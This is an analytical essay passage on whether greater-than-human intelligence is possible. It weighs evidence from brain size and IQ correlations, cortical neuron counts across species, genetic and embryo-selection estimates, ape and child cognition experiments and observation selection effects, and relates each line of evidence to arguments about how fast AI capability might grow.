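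Further brain growth may have added little intelligence, because the delays and wiring that Fox described might make each additional 100 cc of neurons contribute less to thought. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, this is an evolutionary restriction. A machine made of other parts might keep improving where a brain would not, depending on its design.

Alternatively, the extra brain may have added intelligence that did not lead to more surviving children. A hunter-gatherer who could prove theorems might have had no more children than the neighbours, and might have had fewer if thinking about theorems took time away from finding food. This mismatch, called value discordance, doesn't count against developers who want a system that proves theorems, because they have no reason to care whether the ability was useful on the savannah.

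Greater intelligence may achieve little at any task, because the tasks themselves, or a lack of information about the world, limit what any thinker can do. This possibility is the damaging one, because machines would then face the same limit as brains, however much electricity they had. We cannot tell from brain size whether this is so, since selection would have stopped the brain from growing in all three cases.

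## Whether larger brains are more intelligent

Researchers can study how much more intelligent a person with a larger brain would be by comparing people whose brains differ in size and by comparing species. These comparisons give more direct evidence than the history of brain growth, which doesn't show how large the difference would be.

### Brain size and test scores

In 1991, the first team to compare IQ with brain volume measured by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reported a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the two quantities rise in perfect step. Larger studies have found much weaker correlations. In 2005, Michael McDaniel combined samples totaling 1,530 people in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and arrived at the widely quoted figure of 0.33. The figure was 0.29 before an upward correction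 for samples in which people's scores varied unusually little.

Selective publication accounts for part of the strength of the early correlations. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 meta-analysis in which the average correlation was 0.30 in published reports but 0.17 in unpublished ones. The largest meta-analysis so far, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), covers 194 samples and more than 26,000 people, and its main estimate is 0.24. It also repeats the calculation in hundreds of defensible ways, varying which people to include and how to combine the results. The answers ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26, so McDaniel's 0.33 is near the top of the plausible range.

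The measured correlation between brain size and intelligence also depends on the quality of the intelligence test. Nave and colleagues, who published their analysis plan in advance, studied 13,608 people in the UK Biobank and found a correlation of 0.19 after adjusting for height, age, sex, social position and ancestry. Their main test had 13 questions and took two minutes. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used a broader measure based on several tests and found a correlation of 0.276. According to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a reanalysis limited to healthy adults and the better tests found a correlation of 0.39.

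To see what 0.24 means, take a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the best prediction for that person is

0.24 × 15 = 3.6

points above average. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in IQ that brain volume accounts for, which is about 6 percent. If everyone had a brain of exactly the same volume, the standard deviation of IQ would fall only from 15 points to about 14.6.

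### Whether size is the cause

Brain size and intelligence might be correlated without one causing the other. For example, some families may have both better food and better schools. Or clever people may tend to marry people with large heads, so that their children inherit genes for both.

Comparing siblings removes both explanations. Brothers and sisters grow up in the same family, and chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child gets. Small studies had failed to find that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, but *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples and did find it. The correlation within families was 0.18 for brain volume in a sample of 1,022 people, and 0.19 for head circumference in another of 2,698. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, yet are lower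 than the uncorrected 0.24 in the general population, which suggests that some of the usual correlation comes from differences between families. At a correlation of 0.18, a brain one standard deviation larger predicts an IQ about 2.7 points higher.

Genetic studies test the direction of the effect. If a larger brain makes people more intelligent, then any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence. A variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, for instance by changing how synapses adjust. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume*, searched the genomes of 47,316 people for variants linked to brain volume. The 24 most strongly linked variants all affected intelligence in the same direction as brain volume. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to intelligence, only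 151 (62 percent) had a matching effect on brain volume, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

We would expect this pattern if size were a cause, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. Lee and Morris (2025), who consider a causal link probable, note that the perfect agreement weakens when larger studies add more variants. They suspect that volume stands in for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. The estimated genetic overlap has also shrunk. Lee and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.41 between the size of the skull's interior and years of education, using brain data from about 10,000 people. Jansen and colleagues, with nearly five times as many, found 0.22 for brain volume. They also used Mendelian randomization, which treats the variants people happen to inherit as a natural experiment, and estimated that intelligence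 affects brain volume almost as much as volume affects intelligence. They warn that the method relies on strong assumptions, and the result could plausibly mean that some of the variants affect brain volume and intelligence separately.

Taken together, the sibling and genetic studies make it likely that size, or something closely tied to it, has a real but small effect.

### Why nobody can extend the line to a doubled brain

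The standard deviation of human brain volume is about 130 cc, roughly a tenth of the average, so a brain of 2,600 cc, twice the average, would be ten standard deviations above it. If the same slope held for a brain that large, the gain would be 36 IQ points, for an IQ of 136. About one person in 120 already reaches that IQ with a brain of ordinary size.

The prediction is unreliable because researchers have measured the slope only within three standard deviations of the average brain size, the range that includes almost everyone. A doubled brain might do worse than the line predicts because of the wiring and delays that Fox described. But if Lee and Morris are right that volume is a poor stand-in for the number of neurons in certain regions, the slope understates what those neurons contribute, and a brain with twice as many of them could gain far more than 36 points.

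Engineers can make an artificial neural network thousands of times larger and measure how its performance changes. A later section covers the scaling laws they have found this way. For brains, the only evidence on such large differences in size comes from comparing species.

### Whales, elephants and cell counts

An elephant's brain weighs three times as much as a human's and a fin whale's nearly five times as much, but neither animal does mathematics, which seems at first to refute the idea that larger brains are more intelligent. People often reply that brain size should be judged relative to body size, but this doesn't help the argument about AI. That argument concerns how much ability a given amount of brain provides, and a brain would not reason any better if the body around it shrank.

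The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, co-author of the calculation about raw food and brain size, has a better reply. She argues that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, which brain size predicts poorly. To count the neurons, she and Roberto Lent developed the isotropic fractionator, a method that breaks brain tissue down into a liquid suspension.

1. A researcher cuts the brain into pieces and grinds each one in detergent. This breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and each cell has one nucleus.
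2. The researcher stains the nuclei with a dye that glows when it binds to DNA, and shakes the liquid until they are evenly spread.
3. Counting the nuclei in a few tiny samples and multiplying by the total volume gives the number of cells.
4. A second stain marks only the nuclei of neurons, which gives the share of the cells that are neurons.

The older method, stereology, estimates the total number of neurons from counts in thin slices of intact brain. The estimate can be badly wrong if there are few slices and neurons are much denser in some places than in others. Neurons are spread evenly through the soup, so counts from it don't have this problem.

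Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), of Herculano-Houzel's group, applied the method to a whale for the first time in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The figures below come from their paper. For species that nobody has counted this way, they predicted the number from the pattern in related animals.

| Species | Brain mass in grams | Neurons in the cortex, in billions | Basis |
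|---|---|---|---|
| Fin whale | 7,100 | 5.2 | predicted |
| Killer whale | 6,052 | 4.7 | predicted |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 | counted |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | counted |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | counted |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 | counted |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 | counted |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | counted |

Humans have three times as many cortical neurons as an elephant and five times as many as a minke whale. As Fox explained, this is because primate neurons hardly grow as the brain gets larger. According to Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues' figures, a primate cortex must be about 12 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons, while the cortex of other mammals must be about 38 times as heavy. A primate with a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would have about 36 billion cortical neurons.

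These counts answer much of the objection, but only if we ignore the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. An elephant's cerebellum has about 250 billion neurons, 45 for every one in its cortex, so its whole brain has about three times as many neurons as the 86 billion in ours. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that the extra neurons control the trunk or handle very low-pitched calls. That is reasonable, but it means that the theory needs a rule for which neurons to count.

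The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is the most awkward species for the view that the number of cortical neurons determines intelligence. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* used stereology and reported about twice as many neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, as in a human's. If that is right, either pilot whales are more intelligent than humans or the view is wrong. But Herculano-Houzel's group predicts only about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale, less than a tenth of the published count.

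The dispute over the minke whale helps show which side is right. An earlier stereological study estimated that it has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new count. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues point out that the earlier study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons in each brain. Yet the two studies roughly agree on the number of other cells, which are much more common and so easier to estimate from a small sample. I find this persuasive for the minke whale, though the new count comes from half the brain of a single animal. The group also believes that the pilot whale study sampled too little tissue, but nobody has yet counted a pilot whale's cortical neurons with the new method.

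*Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times of delphinids* argues that killer whales and other dolphins have more densely packed cortical neurons than deep-diving whales do. Herculano-Houzel's group replies that such measurements underweight the cortex's outermost layer, which is thick in whales and has few neurons.

Even correct neuron counts would be only a rough guide to ability. A minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer connection points than a giraffe's, and they seem to use some of their energy to produce heat, which a brain surrounded by cold water needs. The chimpanzee has fewer cortical neurons than the gorilla or the orangutan, which have 8 to 9 billion each, but few researchers would call it less intelligent. Nobody has measured how intelligent minke whales are, so the group's placement of them between monkeys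 and great apes applies the theory without testing it.

The pattern between species also doesn't hold between individuals of the same species. Herculano-Houzel's group found that mice with larger brains did not have more neurons. If the same is true of people, the small advantage of a larger human brain must come from something other than more neurons.

Whales and elephants show that more brain tissue does not by itself bring more intelligence. Intelligence may still depend on how many processing units a brain has, what kind they are and how they are connected, which are largely matters of design.

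### Hsu's argument for better brains of the same size

People with brains of the same size differ in intelligence almost as much as people in general do. *Beyond a bigger brain* combined several measures of brain structure, including volume, and accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in cognitive ability. Much of the rest must come from features that scans don't capture well. Many of those features are partly genetic, so genetics offers a way to estimate how much better a brain of ordinary size could be.

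The physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded a company that sells genetic tests of embryos, made the best-known estimate in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He starts from the finding that thousands of genetic variants each influence intelligence very slightly, and that their effects mostly add together. For example, the correlation in IQ is 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.38 for ordinary siblings raised apart, who share about half as much of their variable DNA.

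Suppose there are N such variants, each with an unfavourable form that makes up a fraction p of the copies in the population. An average person then carries about pN unfavourable forms, and the number varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about √(pN). Hsu's illustration uses N = 10,000 and p = 0.1. The average person carries 1,000 unfavourable forms and the standard deviation is about 32. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence carries about 900. A person who carried none would be

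1,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 32

standard deviations above average. Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleagues thought him quicker than any of them, at about six.

Hsu's figure is about 100 standard deviations, because he leaves p out to simplify the algebra. That figure would be right if the favourable and unfavourable forms were equally common, but his data suggest that the unfavourable forms are mostly uncommon. His estimate of 10,000 variants is also weakly supported, since the signal he based it on was smaller than the statistical noise. But even with 1,000 variants, the same calculation gives ten standard deviations, which is still far beyond von Neumann.

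Nobody has seen such a person because the right combination is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Breeders have produced comparable changes in other species by choosing the parents in every generation. After breeders had selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations, the two lines differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day.

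### Choosing embryos

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* how much IQ parents could gain for a child by choosing among embryos created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that a test can measure it perfectly. The expected gain is then 7.5 points multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is expected to exceed the average.

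| Embryos to choose from | Expected lead of the best one | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, and a round of IVF usually produces fewer than ten usable embryos. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Repeated selection could do more. If scientists could grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could produce many generations in the laboratory without waiting for each one to grow up. By their estimate, choosing the best of ten embryos for ten generations would add up to 130 IQ points, or nearly nine standard deviations.

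Real tests are much weaker than this assumes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the variants in ordinary genetic tests could explain about a third of the variation in IQ, which limits the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to 9 points. Existing tests explain less, because researchers do not yet know each variant's effect accurately. Choosing by a score that explained 10 percent of the variation would add about 5 points. Scores also tend to be worse at predicting differences between siblings, which is what choosing among embryos requires. Lee and Morris cite a study in which controlling for the parents' scores reduced the effect of one such score on IQ by about 20 percent, which would reduce the 5 points to 4.

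### How much of the headroom is real

Hsu estimated that researchers would need the genomes and test scores of about a million people to find most of the variants. The intelligence study that Jansen and colleagues used included 269,867 people. More data would improve prediction, but other objections concern whether the headroom exists.

The effects of the variants may stop adding together as more of them are fixed. In Hsu's illustration, nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable forms, and he extends the pattern in that narrow range to zero. This is the same kind of extrapolation as going from ordinary brains to a doubled one. If many of the variants improve the same process in the cell, fixing the first few hundred might leave little for the others to improve. Hsu's best evidence that the effects keep adding is the maize, in which selection kept working far outside the original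 range. But storing oil is much simpler than thinking, and some of the 32 standard deviations came from the line bred for low oil.

Changes that raise intelligence may also do harm. Farm hens, similarly, often break bones because their bodies take calcium from the skeleton to make so many eggshells. *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume* reports that variants linked to a larger skull interior are also linked to a higher risk of Parkinson's disease, but a lower risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The danger is smaller if, as Hsu thinks, most of the unfavourable variants are slightly damaging mutations that natural selection has not yet removed. Removing them would meet Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge, because selection acts too slowly on mutations with tiny effects to have removed them already.

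It is also unclear what such high scores would mean. Among eight billion people, the highest IQ would be only a little more than six standard deviations above average. The figure of thirty-two standard deviations is a count of genetic variants, and no test could confirm that it corresponds to any particular ability. Average scores on some tests rose by as much as 30 points during the twentieth century, far too fast to be genetic, and people improved greatly at some mental skills and hardly at all at others. Hsu can reply that scores predict achievement even at the top of the known range. Among children in the top 1 percent in mathematics at age 13, those who scored at the one-in-10,000 level later earned more doctorates and patents than the rest. This is good evidence about scores within the human range, but not above it.

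Hsu's claim that people could exceed the known human range requires about a fifth of his simple sum to survive these objections, since a fifth of 32 standard deviations is roughly von Neumann's six. Nobody knows whether that much would. The evidence supports modest gains from size alone, at a few IQ points per standard deviation of brain size, and uncertain but possibly very large gains from better design at the same size.

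Hsu's improvements are thousands of small adjustments to a brain that already works. Developers who had built a human-level AI system would also start from something that works, and they could test each adjustment in far less time than a child takes to grow up. If small improvements add up in machines as Hsu expects them to in brains, developers could reach superhuman ability without a fundamentally new design, though they might still have to find a great many improvements.

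## What the step from apes to humans shows

Small changes to an ape brain may have added up to an enormous gain in ability during human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. Human brains are now roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with about two and a half times as many neurons in the cortex, but they have the same main parts, similarly arranged. Humans have since developed the technology to reach the Moon, while chimpanzees still live by foraging in forests. Some writers on AI treat this as a precedent for superhuman intelligence.

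1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly in size and plan.
2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
3. The difference in brains caused the difference in power.
4. Nothing suggests that such gains stop at the human level.
5. Therefore another modest change, this time in a machine, might bring another enormous gain.

The argument is based on the gain in power, not in intelligence, and a small advantage in ability can produce a huge advantage in power if the winner takes everything. Power is a reasonable measure for questions of AI risk, but we can't infer from the moon landing how much more intelligent one human is than one chimpanzee.

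### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the most detailed version of the argument. He thinks most of the gain in intelligence from apes to humans came from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, and not from bigger brains. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if our early ancestors had needed only bigger brains to become human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

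He does conclude that the growth in brain size counts against some sceptics' argument that machine intelligence must stall because every equal gain in ability takes exponentially more hardware. Human ancestors' brains grew three- or fourfold over the whole transition, not a hundredfold.

The growth of the brain also suggests that extra thinking was worth having. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, to save energy. Human brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. But brains could also have grown without better algorithms if food had become easier to get.

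Yudkowsky also sees no sign that improvements became harder to find as brains got better. He uses a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does spread, this takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations in a population of N. With N = 10,000 and an advantage of 1 percent, the mutation has a 2 percent chance and needs about 1,800 generations. With an advantage of 0.01 percent, it has one chance in 5,000 and needs about 184,000 generations, or 4.6 million years at 25 years each. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk that far, human brains could hardly have evolved in the time available.

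This sets a minimum for the benefit in surviving children, but not for the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the two can differ in size. For example, if people competed to marry whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny improvement in intelligence could have led to many more children.

His other evidence is that only one species has language and advanced technology. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, he argues, other species would have had time to catch up. Many animals are poisonous, by contrast, and none has left the others far behind. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the first species to reach the human level may prevent others from reaching it, and that humans are the only surviving hominids. Until fairly recently, humans had near-equals in the Neanderthals, who made tools and used fire.

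The fossil record is good evidence that our ancestors became much more intelligent without a vast increase in brain hardware, though Yudkowsky himself says it reveals very little about the numbers.

### Only just clever enough

Another argument from human origins concerns where we fall in the range of possible intelligence. In *Science AMA series*, a set of answers to readers' questions on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) called humans the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He wrote that we filled that role because we got there first, not because we were the best suited to it.

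Suppose that intelligence rises slowly over millions of years, and that a species starts a civilisation soon after it becomes able to. Technology then develops over thousands of years, which leaves the species' brain little time to evolve further. When members of the species begin to wonder how intelligent they are, they will be only slightly above the minimum needed to start a civilisation.

The dates fit fairly well with the idea that humans have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilization. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago. That delay is only about 5 percent of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. That suggests they had been capable of it for a long time but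 the climate had prevented it, in which case humans were already somewhat above the minimum.

The argument also assumes that intelligence was still rising when civilisation began. If human brain size has not changed in 300,000 years, as Villmoare and Grabowski concluded, evolution may have stopped enlarging the brain long before civilisation. The brain's organisation could have kept improving, but fossils reveal little about it.

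Even if Bostrom is right that humans are near the minimum, we can't infer from that where the maximum is. His argument removes one reason for thinking that humans are near the top, which is that we are the cleverest animals we know of. We need other evidence, such as the physical limits and the genetic estimates, to show that intelligence far above ours is possible or that the next improvement is easy.

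### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans became powerful very quickly but denies that AI must do the same. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology mainly because evolution was not selecting them for it. They evolved to find fruit, climb trees and deal with other chimpanzees. Once selection in our ancestors began to favour making tools and passing on knowledge, those abilities improved fast from a very low starting point.

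AI developers want useful systems from the start. If they aim for usefulness throughout, they should get systems nearly as useful as a person before they get systems more useful than a person. Christiano adds that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. On this view, AI will not remain as useless for science as a chimpanzee for a long time and then suddenly leap ahead.

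An obvious reply is that evolution always selects for fitness, and technology has been extremely good for human fitness. Christiano answers that evolution cannot select for traits based on how they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and someone who shares a useful discovery may gain little even though the group gains a lot.

Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), separates this objection into two claims: that the rise of humans would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along, and that developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. Ngo questions both. There may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and developers could likewise overlook a simple change that would make an AI system much better. But developers would have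 to keep overlooking it while looking for such improvements, which is less plausible than evolution overlooking it.

Aiming at a goal also doesn't guarantee steady progress towards it. People tried to build flying machines for centuries, and their machines were nearly useless until one could produce enough lift and stay under control. If some mental ability has a similar threshold, developers could aim at it and still see a sudden jump.

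Christiano's objection therefore greatly weakens the inference from apes to a sudden leap in AI, without proving that AI will improve smoothly. It doesn't affect the other parts of the precedent. Shulman and Bostrom point out that selection for intelligence competed with selection for the other traits an animal needs, such as resistance to parasites. Developers who concentrate on ability might produce fewer sudden jumps than evolution did but progress much faster overall.

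### Apes, children and puzzle boxes

Many researchers who study human evolution reject the premise that better individual brains gave humans their power. They give more credit to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that build up over generations because people learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this case in *The Secret of Our Success*. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in a place where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers had ordinary human brains but had not learned how to live there, including how to prepare a local fern so that it was safe to eat.

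If culture explains most of our success, young children should be no better than apes at many problems but much better at learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture or copying a solution.

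| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33 to 36% | 33 to 36% |

The chimpanzees were better than the children at adding up quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans differ by having social skills that appear early and let children learn other skills from the people around them, rather than by simply having more general intelligence.

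The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The tests may also miss important differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes, although a baboon's brain weighs only a third as much as a chimpanzee's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Tests on which ravens and chimpanzees score about the same are unlikely to measure whatever lets an adult human learn algebra.

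Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, studied how solutions build on one another. They gave a puzzle box with three stages to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children. They could slide a door to get a small reward, press a button to slide the door further and get a better one, and then turn a dial to reach the best. The children won stickers, and the animals won carrot, apple and grapes.

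The children taught and copied one another and gave stickers away. Dean and colleagues counted 23 clear cases of teaching and 215 gifts. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the reverse. Every child who reached the final stage had copied others or received teaching or gifts.

Victoria Horner, who studies how chimpanzees learn, suggested in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that the children might have been less generous if they had been working for candy. She also thought the results were consistent with cumulative culture being very rare in chimpanzees rather than absent.

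The original experiment did not test whether a child could solve the box alone. To test this, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues gave the same box to 35 other children one at a time (*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, 2020).

| Who tried the box | Time allowed | Reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchins in a group | 53 hours | none |
| Chimpanzees in groups | 30 hours | 1 of 33 |
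| Children in groups | 2.5 hours | 15 of 35 |
| Children alone | 20 minutes | 9 of 35 |

Working in groups clearly helped children get started. Of the 35 children in groups, 27 solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of the 35 who worked alone. But the difference at the final stage was small enough to be due to chance. Reindl and colleagues concluded that teaching, copying and gifts help children with this box but are not necessary.

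Their result also counts against the view that culture explains the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees. A quarter of the children solved the box in 20 minutes with nobody to copy, while chimpanzees in groups almost never did in 30 hours. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the children had grown up with buttons and dials, and an adult told them there were better stickers to win. Still, individual ability is the simplest explanation for at least part of a gap that large.

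### Whether culture is a threshold that a species crosses once

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes how culture could undermine the precedent of the step from apes to humans. Humans may have gained so much over chimpanzees because they crossed the threshold of being able to accumulate knowledge. If so, a machine somewhat cleverer than us would not gain a similar advantage over humans, because we have already crossed that threshold.

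Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* An animal loses nearly everything it has learned when it dies, and evolution makes only tiny changes from one generation to the next. Once people could pass on what they had learned, progress no longer depended on genetic change. Pope argues that developers do not train AI the way evolution shaped animals, so AI systems have no similar bottleneck to escape. Language models, for example, learn from a huge store of human writing from the start.

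One reply is that brains had to change before culture could accumulate. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none has come close to mastering a human language. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra even if someone could transfer skills directly between their brains.

Chimpanzees can learn from others. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave chimpanzees a puzzle that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers taught one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned to solve it. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports the same kind of learning in an insect. The difference between humans and chimpanzees may therefore lie in how accurately humans copy and how often they invent something worth copying, both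 of which depend partly on individual brains. Similarly, according to the 2025 study *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees*, the main differences between humans and other primates may be the way they copy and the scale on which they invent and spread new behaviour.

Culture may also make individuals cleverer. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, although all the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions. If a species has more to learn from others, selection may favour brains that are better at learning in general.

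*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* discusses theories of a runaway process in which more knowledge makes a good brain more useful and better brains produce more knowledge. If these theories are right, human success cannot be divided into a share due to brains and a share due to culture, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided into a share due to its width and a share due to its height. Studying living people also cannot show us how the process began. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that humans have evolved for some ten thousand generations in conditions shaped by culture, so a trait that sets humans apart today may be a result of culture rather than its cause.

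Another reply, from Yudkowsky, is that humans could be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and each child spends years learning what others already know. Machines might copy a skill directly from one system to another.

Whether better sharing would bring another large gain depends on how knowledge accumulates. In Yudkowsky's pessimistic example, the ability to pass on even 1 percent brings most of the benefit, and the other 99 percent adds less. A different simple model gives the opposite answer. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share r of all it knows. The total then settles at

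1 / (1 − r)

units. A species that passes on nothing has one unit, and one that passes on half has two. At 90 percent the total is 10, and at 99 percent it is 100, so the largest gains come when sharing is nearly perfect. Yudkowsky's historical example fits this better. Printing came long after speech and writing, yet the industrial growth that followed it seems to have been much larger than what followed either of them.

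Neither model describes real societies closely. Libraries already preserve far more than anyone can read, so the limit today may be how much one mind can learn and use. Culture weakens the precedent considerably, because AI systems start with human knowledge and cannot repeat the change from having almost none to having a great deal. But culture's role does not show that people have already gained most of the possible benefits of sharing knowledge.

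### Why every civilisation finds that its evolution succeeded

Blind selection produced human intelligence from an ape in a few million years, but Shulman and Bostrom explain why it is risky to infer from this that human intelligence was fairly easy to evolve. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might need such extraordinary luck that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is called an observation selection effect.

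Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules, using a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to, so heads and tails are equally likely before you learn anything else about your situation. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours theories with more observers in your position, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

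The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. Even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against this view would not change the conclusion. Many people distrust a rule that settles a biological question with so little biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, so we have to look for evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee we would see.

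Clever animals outside our own ancestry are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. We could have existed without any of these animals, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can probably get from a simple nervous system to an intelligent animal without extraordinary luck. But no other animal has independently evolved human-level intelligence.

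The timing of evolution gives evidence about that last step. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied what happens if intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. In the rare cases where a burglar succeeds, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is, because a burglar who spent too long on any of them would have run out of time.

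On a planet where intelligence does evolve, hard steps therefore tend to be spread across its whole history. About four fifths of the time during which Earth can support life has passed. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that would produce intelligence this early or earlier is

0.8⁷ ≈ 21 percent.

With 20 hard steps, the chance would be about 1 percent, so there were probably not very many. It is also unlikely that several occurred in the last six million years. If there were seven, and the last one completed the human mind, the chance that any of the other six happened in the last 6 million of roughly 4,000 million years is about 6 × 6 ÷ 4,000, or 0.9 percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

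If even one such step, such as the beginning of language, required an extraordinarily lucky mutation, the few million years it took would be a very misleading guide to how long such a change normally takes. Yudkowsky's evidence of steady progress has the same weakness, because we see only the line of descent that succeeded.

The selection effect does not alter the comparison between human and chimpanzee brains, because researchers can measure how they differ however lucky our ancestors were. It also leaves Bostrom's first-arrival argument mostly unaffected, because that argument already takes into account which species would be asking the question. The argument would be seriously weakened only if the lucky step carried our ancestors well past the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

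For AI, the effect matters most to forecasts of when machines will reach the human level. Developers who had built a human-level system would already have got past any step that was hard in our evolution, so its difficulty would no longer slow them down. But they could not assume that the next improvement would be easy to find just because the step from apes to humans seems to have happened quickly.

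## What changes when biological limits no longer apply

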